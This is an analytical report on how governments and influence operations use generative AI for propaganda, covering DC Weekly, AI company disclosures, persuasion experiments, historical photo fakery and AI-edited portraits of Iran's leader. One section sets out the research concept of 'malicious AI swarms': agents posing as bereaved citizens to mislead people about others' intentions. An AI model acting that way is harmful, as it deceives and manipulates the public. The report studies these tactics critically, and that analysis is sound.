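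Russia's campaign around the 2016 American election also suggests that writing was only part of the work. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, a team of 400 people published almost 1,000 items a week at its height. That is fewer than three per person, although the count may leave out some of what they wrote. The team also had to invent personas and run 470 pages, accounts and groups.

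Governments that could save money with AI don't always adopt it, and those that do don't always use it in the same way. *Generative AI, propaganda, and digital authoritarianism* (Beacken, Trauthig and Woolley, 2026) draws on 93 interviews about how political elites use the technology in Bolivia, Hungary, India, Nigeria, Tunisia and Turkey. Local political, economic and social conditions shaped its adoption more than its technical capabilities did. Elites mostly added it to methods they already used, such as automated accounts and crudely edited videos.

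### A propaganda site before and after AI

DC Weekly looked like an American news site but belonged to a Russian influence operation. Its journalists were fictional, and most of its articles came from other publications. These borrowed articles made the site look genuine so that it could also carry invented stories, largely about corruption in Ukraine. Until September 2023, the operators copied articles almost word for word from outlets such as the Russian state broadcaster RT. On 20 September, they began using an OpenAI model to rewrite them.

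Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, compared the site before and after its operators adopted AI, using 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Output had fallen in the two months before adoption, so they used the busier period before that as their baseline. With AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in that period.

AI seems to have helped the operators mainly by giving them more material to use. They could now translate Russian state media into English, or take a Fox News article and give it the slant they wanted. It probably didn't save them writing time, because they had previously copied articles, which takes even less effort than asking a model to rewrite them. Notes from the model, left in the articles by accident, show that the operators told it to be cynical about NATO and the American government. They also had it score articles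 for importance, presumably to help them choose. Wack and colleagues can't rule out that something else about the operation changed at the same time.

They also report that the content became more diverse. Its average entropy, the measure Munger and colleagues applied to Venezuelan politicians, rose from 0.29 to 0.45. However, this is an average of each article's entropy, so the increase shows that individual articles mixed more topics. A site that published 28 articles, each entirely on a different topic, would score 0. The site's use of a wider range of publications is better evidence of variety.

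DC Weekly's best-known success was a false story that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users repeated it, including members of the US Congress. The rewritten articles probably made the site more convincing to anyone who looked it up, but the story spread because people with audiences shared it.

### Passing as ordinary people

Readers and platforms can easily tell that 500 accounts are coordinated when they all post the same sentence, but a model can reword the sentence for each account. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around their 2024 elections, including fact-checkers, officials, influencers and political consultants. An Indian influencer told them that varied captions helped to get a hashtag trending because fact-checkers noticed repetitive ones. Indian operators still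 paid people to post, since labour was cheap, and used AI to vary the words.

In Taiwan, people who track disinformation used to recognise many mainland Chinese posts by mistakes in converting simplified characters into the traditional ones used in Taiwan. Models help propagandists avoid these mistakes, but fluent writing can also give an account away. Ethan Tu, founder of the research organisation Taiwan AI Labs, became suspicious of accounts that argued on a Taiwanese forum while also arguing in good English about American affairs, which few real people do. The Taiwanese interviews were all with people trying to catch propagandists, so they leave out whatever those people missed.

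Operators can also expose themselves by being careless. The notes left in DC Weekly's articles included a disclaimer that the views were not necessarily those of Fox News. A quick check by a person would have caught this, so operators may find it hard to avoid the cost of human readers shown in the table.

Models perform worse in languages with little training text. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues examine Mali and Ethiopia and expect human operators there to keep supplying local knowledge, credibility and access to platforms. These limits are a serious obstacle for a foreign government, but less of one for a government hiding a crisis in its own country, because it already employs people who know the place names, the slang and what residents are angry about.

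AI may also change what propagandists aim for. Two Six Technologies, a company that sells analysis of influence campaigns, examined pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X from 2024 to 2026. It concluded that the operators were making accounts behave more like people instead of simply posting more. The finding depends on the company's own method of deciding which accounts are fake, but it makes sense, because another thousand posts may achieve less than one trusted account on a platform already full of AI text.

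### Reaching an audience

The text of a propaganda post may matter little to how many people see it. A ChatGPT user linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and six of them later appeared on different X accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that one received more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while another received 57 on an account with 827. Six tweets are a tiny sample, but they came from the same prompt, so audience size is a much more likely explanation for the difference than the quality of the writing.

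An audience is also harder to buy than text. The same user worked on plans for influence campaigns in Africa that included paid articles, local agents and large public events. The most ambitious had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year, more than 20 times the assumed cost of writing 448 million posts. Daepp and colleagues describe a grey market in which Indian political campaigns hire influencers and pay content farms, which build up online audiences to sell. The quality varies. One customer bought supportive comments, then discovered that the same accounts had posted for the party she opposed.

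OpenAI also banned an account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement, who had asked ChatGPT to edit progress reports on what they called "cyber special operations". The reports described an operation that ran Chinese AI models on its own computers but still relied on at least hundreds of staff, who used thousands of fake accounts. Its tactics included flooding conversations critical of the Communist Party with praise for the party or irrelevant material. This is some of the most direct evidence that people working for a state have combined AI with flooding, though it comes from officials describing their own work to their superiors.

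The part of this work that OpenAI could check achieved very little. The user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, now prime minister, and it refused. The campaign apparently went ahead without its help. On one YouTube channel that OpenAI linked to the campaign, no video had more than four views by late November 2025, and the tweets typically drew no response. The user said platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days.

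Operations did better when they reached an audience that someone else had built. In October 2026 OpenAI described an Iranian operation that ran seven fake journalists and generated batches of social media comments. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the comments drew few likes, views or replies. But about a dozen publications, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers, ran nearly 100 of the fake journalists' articles. A Russian operation disclosed on the same day used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents, and some of its false claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. It also ran a research centre in Latin America whose local employees apparently didn't know who they were working for.

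*OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated the two campaigns 4 and 5 on a six-point severity scale, the first it had considered high-impact. The scale measures how far a campaign spreads, so a high rating doesn't mean that anyone changed their mind. OpenAI wrote that the operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" and that AI made some of the work easier.

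The cases in AI companies' reports are not a representative sample of how governments use AI. Anthropic writes in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that it chose its most notable and novel cases over typical ones. Companies also can't see what a government does with an open-weight model on its own machines, and the most skilled operators may be the least likely to be caught.

A more basic reason for caution is that most of these campaigns targeted foreigners on platforms that the government behind them didn't control. A government hiding a crisis at home may be able to order platforms to leave its fake accounts alone and delete competing posts. It can also put comments under news stories that people are already reading. The four views in Japan are therefore weak evidence of what the same officials could do on Weibo.

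Propaganda can also reach people through language models trained on it, even if hardly anyone reads the original. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. They infer that the articles are mainly meant to be collected by the software that gathers training text for language models. If so, the network is deliberately trying to influence models through their training data, as Chinese state media may have done by accident, and cheap writing is much more useful for this than for winning followers.

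### Agents that pose as citizens

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues are mainly concerned about what they call malicious AI swarms. They define a swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, and adapt to people's reactions. The agents need little human supervision and can work on several platforms. Older networks of automated accounts repeat messages on a schedule, whereas agents in a swarm could join a discussion months before a crisis, talk about football, and then answer each person individually when the crisis comes.

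A swarm could discourage protest without disputing any facts about a disaster, by misleading people about what others intend to do. In the earlier example of the flooded valley, each of 100 bereaved households will march only if it expects at least 30 others to. Even if everyone has heard the true death toll, 40 agents could pose as bereaved neighbours in the households' online group and say that they have accepted compensation and just want to be left in peace. The real households may then conclude that too few people will march, and stay home.

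This would be difficult in a valley where the families know one another, but easier in a large city or among relatives who are scattered across a country and have met only online.

Writing in October 2026, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues found no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms of AI agents running influence operations at scale. They expect people and AI to work together first, which fits the available cases, where operators automated parts of their work. Graphika, a company that studies online networks, found that operations aimed at elections in Bangladesh, in Colombia and among Tibetans used AI to write in local languages, automate distribution and coordinate fake accounts. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), operators using accounts that probably originated in China asked ChatGPT for code to help them manage their social media accounts.

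The Chinese company GoLaxy privately claimed that its "Smart Propaganda System" could target individual internet users and reshape public opinion for the Chinese government, according to a *New York Times* report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. A research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded GoLaxy in 2010, and in 2025 researchers at Vanderbilt University revealed a cache of its internal papers, now public as *The GoLaxy Documents*. Defense One (2025) reports that GoLaxy has run campaigns against Hong Kong and Taiwan, but that nobody has publicly confirmed that the government controls it directly. The internal papers are good evidence of what the company wanted to sell but weaker evidence of how well it worked, because a company seeking government contracts has reason to exaggerate.

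### Do the posts change anyone's mind?

In experiments, AI-written propaganda generally persuades people about as well as human-written propaganda. Wack and colleagues showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine that DC Weekly had published before or after it adopted AI. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with an article's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance, and readers found the site equally credible either way. Wack and colleagues read this as support for an earlier, larger experiment, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024), which compared AI-written articles with real ones from covert campaigns.

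These results mean that a propagandist can switch to AI without losing persuasiveness. They don't show that AI makes each article more persuasive, or that people would have read the articles without being paid by researchers. In Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the content, and Schroeder, Cha and colleagues cite research that found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout.

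Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to flooding in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*. They took repeated messages from two real disinformation campaigns, one about the 2020 American election and one about COVID-19. Some of their 1,200 participants saw identical copies of a message, some saw versions that ChatGPT had reworded, and the rest saw control posts. Neither the copies nor the reworded versions had a significant overall effect on whether people believed the claims.

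The reworded posts did change what people thought others believed. Participants who saw them gave higher estimates of support for the campaign's general story than the control group did, whereas the effect of identical copies was not statistically significant. A direct comparison of reworded posts with identical copies found no significant difference, so the study doesn't establish that rewording works better, although Daepp and colleagues cite it that way. The estimated effect of rewording was also imprecise, with a plausible range from close to zero to almost double the estimate.

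This may still be the most useful result of the three experiments for a government worried about protest. The effect was stronger among participants who knew less about the subject, and nearly everyone knows little at the start of a crisis. However, that finding came from an exploratory analysis, and the participants read posts meant to spread a false story rather than searching for a true one. A better test of flooding would put one real report of a disaster among 20 or 200 AI-written posts and measure how many people found it, remembered it and thought that others had seen it.

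### Propaganda that doesn't pretend to be real

Much AI propaganda is not meant to pass as a genuine recording. Daepp and colleagues found that many political creators in India made it obvious that they had used AI, partly to avoid lawsuits and protect their reputations. They describe "soft fakes", such as a video that put the prime minister's face on a dancing rapper, and "deep roasts", which mock opponents in the same way. One consultant said his team had deliberately made a candidate's picture more cartoonish. He said viewers who liked the message "do not care whether the image is real".

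This kind of material suits a government that wants to distract people. Suppose an army loses several hundred soldiers, and that evening its government releases an animated video of enemy leaders, drawn as toys, running away from a giant missile. Nobody mistakes the video for news footage, so fact-checkers have nothing to correct and an "AI-generated" label adds no information. If people share the video and argue about it, they may spend less time asking about the soldiers.

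AI makes such videos much cheaper and faster to produce. A consultant in India showed Daepp and colleagues how he could make a video of a message he would once have sent as text or a still picture. The speed could matter in the first hours after bad news, before an animation studio could finish a video. But governments at war also release propaganda when the news is good, so a video that follows bad news is not necessarily a distraction. Daepp and colleagues also didn't measure whether the videos drew viewers' attention away from anything else.

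### Can opponents use the same tools?

If AI reduces the work of writing, it should most help the groups with the fewest writers. A government with 2 million paid commentators gains little from another thousand, but an opposition group with five volunteers can use AI to produce leaflets, translate testimony and answer questions at any hour. Daepp and colleagues interviewed a consultant from northern India who used ChatGPT to work with local staff whose languages he didn't speak. A small human rights group could benefit in the same way.

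Schroeder, Cha and colleagues give two reasons to expect opponents to gain less from generative AI. Social media tends to reward outrage and fear, which manipulators are more willing to exploit, and people with scruples won't impersonate or deceive others. The second reason doesn't apply to every opponent, since some opposition movements use fake accounts too. Some people also think honest speech can win without such methods. According to an opinion article on StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checking site, independent media, fact-checkers and plain-spoken politicians did more to defeat the AI-backed messaging of Hungary's Fidesz party than any platform rule did. This may not hold in countries where the government can jail journalists.

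The government's power to delete its opponents' posts, protect its own accounts and arrest people gives it a larger advantage than anything to do with writing. It can also find out who is using the tools. Indian fact-checkers saw less use of the voice-cloning software ElevenLabs after the company introduced a fee of $1 a month. Daepp and colleagues think this was because payment tied users to their real identities, since the amount was negligible. Being identified is far more dangerous for a dissident than for a propaganda office. Commercial chatbots may also refuse to help dissidents. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models refused most requests for help with organising people.

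Even without these advantages, the government would risk less than the opposition by flooding a topic with generated posts. Suppose a witness's report of a massacre is one of 100 posts about a town, and the government adds 900 cheerful ones. The report is now one post in 1,000. If the opposition has a model write 900 versions of the report, 901 of 1,900 posts will mention the massacre, and anyone who searches will see it. But readers can no longer tell which account came from the person who was there, and if they learn that software wrote most of the versions, they may dismiss the original too. The government loses much less when people discover its fakes, because they still make the report harder to find. AI is probably more useful to the opposition for translating the witness's report than for writing more versions of it.

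## Faked and staged official images before generative AI

Flooding can work even if nobody believes the posts, but a faked photograph helps a government only if somebody takes it as evidence. Long before generative AI, officials produced misleading pictures in four ways:

- Removal takes something out of an image, such as a politician who has fallen from favour.
- Addition puts something in, such as an extra missile.
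- False labelling gives an image the wrong date, place or description without changing the image itself.
- Staging arranges a real scene so that an honest photograph of it will mislead.

After the Gyirong flood, for example, officials could have erased the wreckage from a photograph, pasted in an intact building, reissued a photograph from the year before, or cleaned one street and invited a camera crew to film it.

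A single picture can be both staged and retouched. As Berlin fell in 1945, the Soviet photographer Yevgeny Khaldei posed soldiers raising a flag on the roof of the Reichstag. One of them wore a watch on each wrist, which suggested he had been looting. Khaldei removed one watch before a Moscow magazine printed the photograph. He also added smoke from another picture.

### Stalin's missing colleagues

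In April 1925 Stalin posed for a photograph with nine other men at a party conference. A 1939 version shows him with only three of them. According to Tate, the British museum group that holds both versions, two of the six missing men had killed themselves, Stalin's police had shot three, and the sixth died in the Gulag.

Index on Censorship's *The Commissar Vanishes* (2017) describes how retouchers removed such people with scalpel and airbrush. The article takes its title from a 1997 book by David King, a British designer who spent decades collecting Soviet photographs. The historian Robert Conquest, reviewing the book for the Hoover Institution, describes a picture in which retouchers replaced the revolutionary Lev Kamenev with a bush. In another, they replaced the secret police chief Nikolai Yezhov with a stretch of canal.

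Conquest divides the victims into two groups. Kamenev and Leon Trotsky remained in official history as traitors, so removing them from old photographs hid the fact that they had helped lead the revolution. Others, including several members of Stalin's Politburo, disappeared from public life, and nobody mentioned them for decades. In their case the retouching helped hide the purge itself, at least from foreigners and later generations. It can't have fooled the victims' families and colleagues, but people who knew the truth were too frightened to keep evidence of it, and many cut or inked the faces out of their own books.

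King exposed the retouching by finding older copies. When he asked Soviet archives for pictures of Trotsky in 1970, staff said they had none. But in the 1920s and 1930s the Communist International, Moscow's organisation for foreign communist parties, had sent huge quantities of photographs and magazines abroad, where Soviet retouchers couldn't reach them. King bought them from second-hand bookshops, news agencies and private owners, and compared them with the later versions. The Maclean's article *Now you see him* describes a 1934 album about Uzbekistan in which someone had covered the faces of purged leaders with black ink. King found an untouched copy in Berlin.

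Removing someone from official photographs can also start rumours about what the removal is meant to hide. The cosmonaut Valentin Bondarenko died in a training accident in 1961, and the Soviet government airbrushed him out of group photographs. He had already appeared in published photographs, so people noticed his absence and began to suspect that cosmonauts were dying in secret launches. The government did not admit to his death until 1986.

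Democratic governments have removed things from photographs too. In 2019 the US National Archives displayed a large photograph of the 2017 Women's March in which it had blurred criticism of President Trump on protesters' signs. The Archives said it had wanted to stay out of political controversy, and apologised after a *Washington Post* reporter noticed the blurring. The blurring hid some of the protesters' message, but nobody could have hidden the march itself, which filled the streets of Washington.

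### Extra missiles and a flooded window

In July 2008 a website linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards published a photograph of four missiles taking off, and newspapers around the world printed it. Bloggers noticed that parts of the smoke were copies of one another, and another photograph of the same test showed only three missiles in the air and a fourth still on its launcher. Agence France-Presse (AFP), which had distributed the altered picture, issued a correction the next day. The Iranians had hidden a failed launch, mainly from foreign governments they wanted to impress.

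News agencies have withdrawn several North Korean state photographs for similar reasons. In 2013 AFP withdrew one of a military exercise after a photo editor at *The Atlantic* noticed that some of the hovercraft were copies. After Kim Jong-il's funeral in 2011, agencies withdrew a picture from which someone had removed a group of men standing beside the procession. The men were visible in a Japanese agency's photograph taken within moments of the first, from almost the same place. It seems they were removed to make the picture neater rather than to hide anything important.

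Earlier that year the Associated Press had withdrawn a North Korean picture of people wading through floodwater because it appeared to exaggerate the flooding. Observers suspected the government wanted more foreign aid. A state may therefore fake a crisis as well as hide one, depending on the audience.

The North Korean photographs most relevant to hiding a crisis are less certainly fake. Kim had a stroke in August 2008, and in November state media published pictures of him standing with soldiers. *The Times* of London suggested that at least one might be a composite. If so, it hid a leader's incapacity, which very few people could have observed directly. But nobody produced an unaltered original, and the picture may have been genuine.

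During the Chennai floods of 2015, India's Press Information Bureau posted a photograph of Prime Minister Narendra Modi looking out of an aircraft window, with a clear view of flooded buildings pasted into it. Twitter users noticed within hours and posted versions with other scenes in the window. The bureau deleted the picture and called it an "error of judgement". The picture gave false evidence of how closely Modi had inspected the flood, though it didn't hide the flood itself.

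### Real pictures with false descriptions

In November 2017 the Russian defence ministry posted what it called irrefutable evidence that American forces in Syria were protecting Islamic State fighters. Online investigators, including the group Bellingcat, found within hours that one image came from promotional footage for a mobile game. Others came from videos the Iraqi military had released the year before. The ministry blamed a civilian employee and replaced the images, but stood by the accusation. Although the game image did not show a real event, the ministry faked its evidence mainly by mislabelling existing images.

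Earlier images from the same ministry are a better example of concealment. In July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. Investigators traced the missile to Russia and found that it was launched from territory held by pro-Russian separatists. The ministry published satellite photographs that supposedly showed Ukrainian missile launchers near the area at the time. Bellingcat compared these photographs with commercial satellite images of the same places and concluded that the ministry had put false dates on its photographs.

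### Scenes staged for visitors

Theresienstadt (Terezín in Czech) was a ghetto where the Nazis held Jews, many of whom they later sent to Auschwitz. In June 1943 the Nazis agreed in principle to let the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) inspect it. According to holocaust.cz's *Embellishment and the visit of the International Committee of the Red Cross*, they hoped to discredit the growing number of reports that Germany was murdering Europe's Jews.

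The SS then made prisoners repair the streets, plant roses and build a playground and a bandstand. A building became a school, though no lessons ever took place there. In May 1944 the SS deported 7,500 people to Auschwitz to reduce the overcrowding. On 23 June the ICRC's delegate, Maurice Rossel, and two Danish officials spent about eight hours following a route that the SS had checked several times. They saw a children's opera "as if by chance".

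Rossel took 38 photographs at Theresienstadt. Those published by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum show children playing and a crowd probably watching a football match. Nobody retouched them, and the place, date and photographer are genuine. His report called Theresienstadt a "final camp" from which people were not normally sent elsewhere. That autumn the SS deported more than 18,000 of its prisoners to Auschwitz.

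People still disagree about whether the staging fooled Rossel. The ICRC historian Daniel Palmieri argues that it did not. The Nazis had postponed the visit five times, and Rossel knew from visiting prisoner-of-war camps that officials tidied up before inspections. Rossel was surprised to find food that was unavailable even in Prague. Palmieri also reads hidden scepticism into Rossel's photographs, including five of a fire drill.

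This is an ICRC historian's defence of an ICRC delegate, and the reading of the photographs is speculative. A delegate might take five pictures of a fire drill only because his hosts were showing it to him. Private doubts would not explain why Rossel repeated the false claim about deportations. Survivors could describe the deception publicly after the camp's liberation in May 1945, but the ICRC left the visit out of its 1946 report on the concentration camps.

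The May Day parade in Kyiv in 1986 took much less preparation because the danger was invisible. Five days earlier a reactor had exploded at Chernobyl, about 100 kilometres to the north, and the wind had since turned towards the city. Soviet officials had radiation measurements but went ahead with the parade, which included children. Ukrainian officials later said Moscow had insisted on it. The pictures of cheerful crowds were real, and they helped persuade Soviet citizens and foreigners that life in Kyiv was normal.

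Monitors at a Swedish nuclear power station had already detected the fallout on 28 April, which forced Moscow to admit the accident. People in Kyiv could hear about it on foreign radio, but they couldn't see or feel how much radiation they were receiving. The thousands of people at the parade were therefore no better able to expose the deception than those watching on television.

### How long the fakes lasted

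| Image | Method | Who exposed it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalin's colleagues | Removal | A collector with older copies | Decades |
| Theresienstadt | Staging | Survivors | About 11 months |
| Parade in Kyiv | Staging | Foreign monitors, later Soviet documents | Days for the fallout, years for the secret records |
| Flight 17 satellite images | False labelling | Bellingcat | About 10 months |
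| Women's March signs | Removal | A reporter | About 8 months |
| North Korean hovercraft | Addition | A photo editor | Days |
| Iranian missiles | Addition | Bloggers and news agencies | One day |
| Modi at the window | Addition | Twitter users | Hours |
| Game footage from "Syria" | False labelling | Online investigators | Hours |

Nearly all the people who exposed these fakes were outsiders, and most of them needed another picture or measurement more than forensic software. People generally exposed the recent fakes faster because governments had put them online, where thousands could compare them with other images. But the altered Women's March photograph went undetected for months in a busy museum even though the original was easy to find, perhaps because few visitors had any reason to look for it.

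Staging is difficult to expose in this way because there is no unaltered version to find. Provenance, meaning a verifiable record of where an image came from and how it was changed, would have shown that Rossel's photographs were authentic. To discover the staging, an investigator would have needed to speak privately to a prisoner or follow a deportation train.

The table is also biased because it can't include fakes that were never caught. Conquest points out that if only the retouched version of a Soviet photograph had survived, historians would probably have accepted it. This bias affects estimates of how quickly fakes are caught, as well as how many there are. Suppose a government publishes 60 fakes of places where foreign reporters also took pictures, and 40 of a closed region. If outsiders catch the first 60 within a day and never catch the other 40, every known fake will have been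 caught within a day. The Iranian missile case is therefore of little use in estimating how long a false picture of a remote Tibetan town would go undetected.

A fake can also succeed before anyone exposes it. Newspapers ran the Iranian photograph on their front pages before the correction appeared, and some readers probably never saw the correction. A fake that goes unexposed for three days may be enough for a government trying to get through the first week of a crisis.

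### Television from the other side

In 1989, a large part of the East German public could check its government's account of events. Tens of thousands of people were leaving the country, many through Hungary, and state media played down or distorted the exodus. Many East Germans had direct evidence of it because a colleague or neighbour had not come back from holiday. Western television showed them that the same thing was happening all over the country, though reception was poor in some areas, particularly around Dresden.

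*Sometimes less is more* uses both this difference in reception and daily changes in what Western channels reported. As an invented example, suppose that after a week of heavy Western coverage, disapproval of state television rises by 20 percentage points where people can receive Western channels and by 5 points where they can't. If disapproval would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both areas, the coverage accounts for the 15-point difference. This comparison is stronger evidence of the coverage's effect than a finding that viewers of Western television were more critical.

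Leaving news out and inventing it probably carry different risks. A viewer who sees refugees on a Western channel but not on her own country's can suppose that the editors at home are being cautious, but an invented story is harder to excuse. In September 1989 the party newspaper *Neues Deutschland* ran an interview with a railway cook who said that traffickers had drugged him with a menthol cigarette in Budapest and taken him to the West. Readers who had watched other East Germans leave willingly had good reason not to believe it, and the newspaper later apologised. Gläßel and Paula's summary of the study treats omission and falsification together as disinformation, so it doesn't establish whether viewers resented one more than the other.

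The survey also measured approval of state media, which is not the same as willingness to protest. The introduction to Buhl (1990), a study of Western television's influence in East Germany, concludes that the news prepared people for change and sped up the revolution but did not start it. Meyen and Scheu are more sceptical about foreign broadcasting in general and point out that researchers often can't establish how many people use it. Kern and Hainmueller's *Opium for the Masses* (2009) found that access to Western television made East Germans more satisfied with their government, apparently because they enjoyed the entertainment.

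These findings can all be true. Western television may have made life in East Germany more bearable for years, then turned viewers against state media once they could compare Western and state accounts of a crisis. If so, a government can safely let people watch foreign entertainment only until it needs to lie about something important.

### Do doctored photographs change memories?

A false picture might also affect how people remember an event after they have learned what happened. Sacchi, Agnoli and Loftus (2007) tested this in *Changing History* with photographs of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protest and a 2003 anti-war protest in Rome. Their 299 participants were aged 19 to 84, according to Live Science's *Fake Photos Alter Real Memories*. Some saw the original photographs, and others saw doctored versions in which the researchers had added a crowd of onlookers beside the man facing the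 tanks in Beijing, and riot police and a masked protester to the march in Rome.

People who saw the doctored Beijing picture gave higher estimates of how many people had taken part. Those who saw the doctored Rome picture remembered more violence, damage and injuries, and were less willing to join future protests. A government that feared demonstrations could therefore discourage them by making a past one look violent. But both pictures made an event look larger or worse, and a government hiding a massacre would want it to look smaller or less violent.

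A doctored picture can still affect people's beliefs about an event when they are told it is fake. In *Changing beliefs about past public events with believable and unbelievable doctored photographs*, Nash reports three experiments with pictures that added protesters and unrest to the 2012 Olympic torch relay or the 2011 British royal wedding. The pictures had small effects on some of the participants' beliefs about the events, and the effects were similar when the picture carried a disclaimer or was an obviously poor fake. Nash suggests that a picture can make an event easier to imagine, or make a false detail feel familiar, even when the viewer doesn't trust it.

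AI can make such pictures without a skilled retoucher. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) showed 200 Americans 24 images, had them play Pac-Man for two minutes, and then showed them a second set. Depending on the group, the second set contained the same images, AI-edited versions, AI-generated videos of the originals, or AI-generated videos of the edited versions. The researchers had edited 12 of the images, for instance by adding a military vehicle or removing signs of melting ice. After seeing the second set, participants answered questions about the originals.

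| Second set | Average wrong answers about the 12 images |
|---|---|
| The same images | 2.3 |
| Videos of the originals | 2.8 |
| Edited images | 3.8 |
| Videos of the edited images | 4.6 |

People who saw edited images, or videos made from them, gave significantly more wrong answers than people who saw the originals. These two groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the study doesn't establish that video makes a false picture more misleading. People who saw videos of edited images were also more confident in their wrong answers, although the interface had labelled the pictures as AI-enhanced.

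Pataranutaporn and colleagues count every wrong answer as a false memory, but some were probably guesses, since people who saw the same images twice also got about a fifth of the answers wrong. Participants looked at each original image for only five seconds on average. Someone who spent weeks without power after a flood would have much stronger memories to compare with a picture of a brightly lit town.

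It is also unclear how much of the effect depends on pictures. In *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025) reviewed 22 studies of deepfakes, AI-made videos that typically put one person's face on another's body. They found inconclusive evidence that deepfakes are uniquely persuasive, partly because many of the experiments did not compare them with written falsehoods. The study of the Beijing and Rome photographs also lacked a comparison with written falsehoods. In earlier experiments that included one, doctored photographs produced no more false memories than written accounts did.

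Pictures and words may deceive people most effectively together. Strange, Garry and colleagues showed people true and false news headlines, some with a loosely related photograph. The photographs made people more likely to say they remembered events that had never happened. The photographs were unaltered, so a government could get a similar effect by putting a false headline above a picture from its archive.

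## Creating false normalcy with generated images

A government hiding a crisis can remove the evidence, but it can also publish a reassuring picture to take the evidence's place. Such a picture is false normalcy if it meets four conditions:

- A real crisis exists.
- The picture shows ordinary life or a working government, and so helps to conceal the crisis.
- The publisher presents the picture as current and true.
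- The publisher is the state or somebody acting for it.

A generated video of lorries driving through an undamaged port would have met all four conditions if the county government had posted it on the morning after the Gyirong flood with the caption "Business as usual today". The same video would not have been false normalcy if a lorry driver had posted it as a joke, or if the government had captioned it "How the new port will look". Genuine images can also meet every condition, as the photographs of the 1986 May Day parade in Kyiv do.

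### A leader nobody has seen

Mojtaba Khamenei became Iran's supreme leader on 8 March 2026, and by early December the public had still not seen or heard him. American and Israeli air strikes on 28 February had wounded him and killed his father and predecessor, Ali Khamenei. Reuters' *Iran's new supreme leader has severe and disfiguring wounds* cites three people close to his inner circle, who said that the attack had disfigured his face and badly injured one or both legs, but that he was mentally sharp and taking part in meetings. Other reports have placed him in intensive care or outside Iran, or suggested that he is dead.

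Iranian officials say Mojtaba Khamenei is staying out of sight to avoid assassination, and President Masoud Pezeshkian said in May that he had met him and that his condition was improving, according to Aaj TV's *How the absence of Mojtaba Khamenei is becoming a liability for Iran* (2026). His absence is common knowledge, but the government is hiding how badly he is hurt and, if his injuries are worse than it admits, that he may not be governing.

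The security explanation is plausible, since the war's first strikes killed his father. It explains why he doesn't appear in public, but it explains less well why nobody has released a recording of his voice. One senior official said the government had published no details about him for fear of leaks that would help the United States target him. Other men under threat have risked appearing in public. Ahmad Vahidi, who leads the Revolutionary Guards, had been out of sight for almost five months when state media photographed him beside Ali Khamenei's coffin in July, as Karimi and Gambrell (2026) report in *In Iran, regime officials who survived the war intended to kill them*.

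Khamenei has communicated only in writing. A television newsreader read his first message on 12 March (NDTV, *Mojataba Khamenei's Cardboard Cutout Video Viral Amid His Public Absence*) while viewers saw a still image (IBTimes UK, *Is Iran's Supreme Leader Mojtaba Khamenei Dead, Disabled, or Hiding?*, 2026). He had issued about a dozen messages by 4 June (AFP in Space War, *Mojtaba Khamenei*). He sent nothing to the main ceremonies of his father's funeral in July. On 11 July, after the ceremonies, he promised revenge in a message (RTVE, *Mojtaba Jameneí promete vengar la muerte de su padre*, 2026).

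Later news reports included official accounts of Mojtaba Khamenei but no new pictures. In late October the judiciary announced that its chief had met Khamenei, but it gave no date or place and released no footage. On 5 December the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told a conference in Doha that he had still never met Khamenei but that the leader was "in full control of everything". Both statements appear in Israel National News' *Iran's Foreign Minister admits he has yet to meet Mojtaba Khamenei* (2026).

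### The portraits

Within days of Khamenei's appointment, an X account in his name posted a portrait that Iranian media published widely. NDTV's *Mojtaba Khamenei's Profile Photo Flagged As AI-Generated Amid Injury Reports* reports that Shayan Sardarizadeh, a BBC Verify journalist, examined it the same day. Google's detection software found a watermark, a hidden signal that an AI tool puts in its output so software can recognise it later. Sardarizadeh also found what seemed to be the original, a photograph several years old of Khamenei at a pro-government rally. Somebody had used AI to remove the background and the people around him.

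Data linked to the account reportedly placed it in the Netherlands. That could mean a foreigner ran it, or only that its operators connected to X through a computer there. Iranian media used the picture widely, which is better evidence that the state approved of it.

A second case came in July, when CBC's *Photo of Iran's supreme leader is AI-edited* (2026) found that Google's AI tools had either edited or generated the latest photograph of the leader circulating in Iranian media. This is weaker evidence of state involvement than publication by the leader's own office, because editors can copy pictures from social media.

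In the third case, it is clearer who published the image. On 24 September, Díaz-Merry (2026), in *La nueva foto oficial del líder supremo de Irán*, reported that the X profiles of Iran's supreme leader had posted a new official photograph, and concluded that it had been edited with AI. The post carried the label "created with AI". If X added the label, the account's operators may still have hoped that viewers would take the picture for an ordinary photograph, but if the operators added it themselves, they were telling viewers not to.

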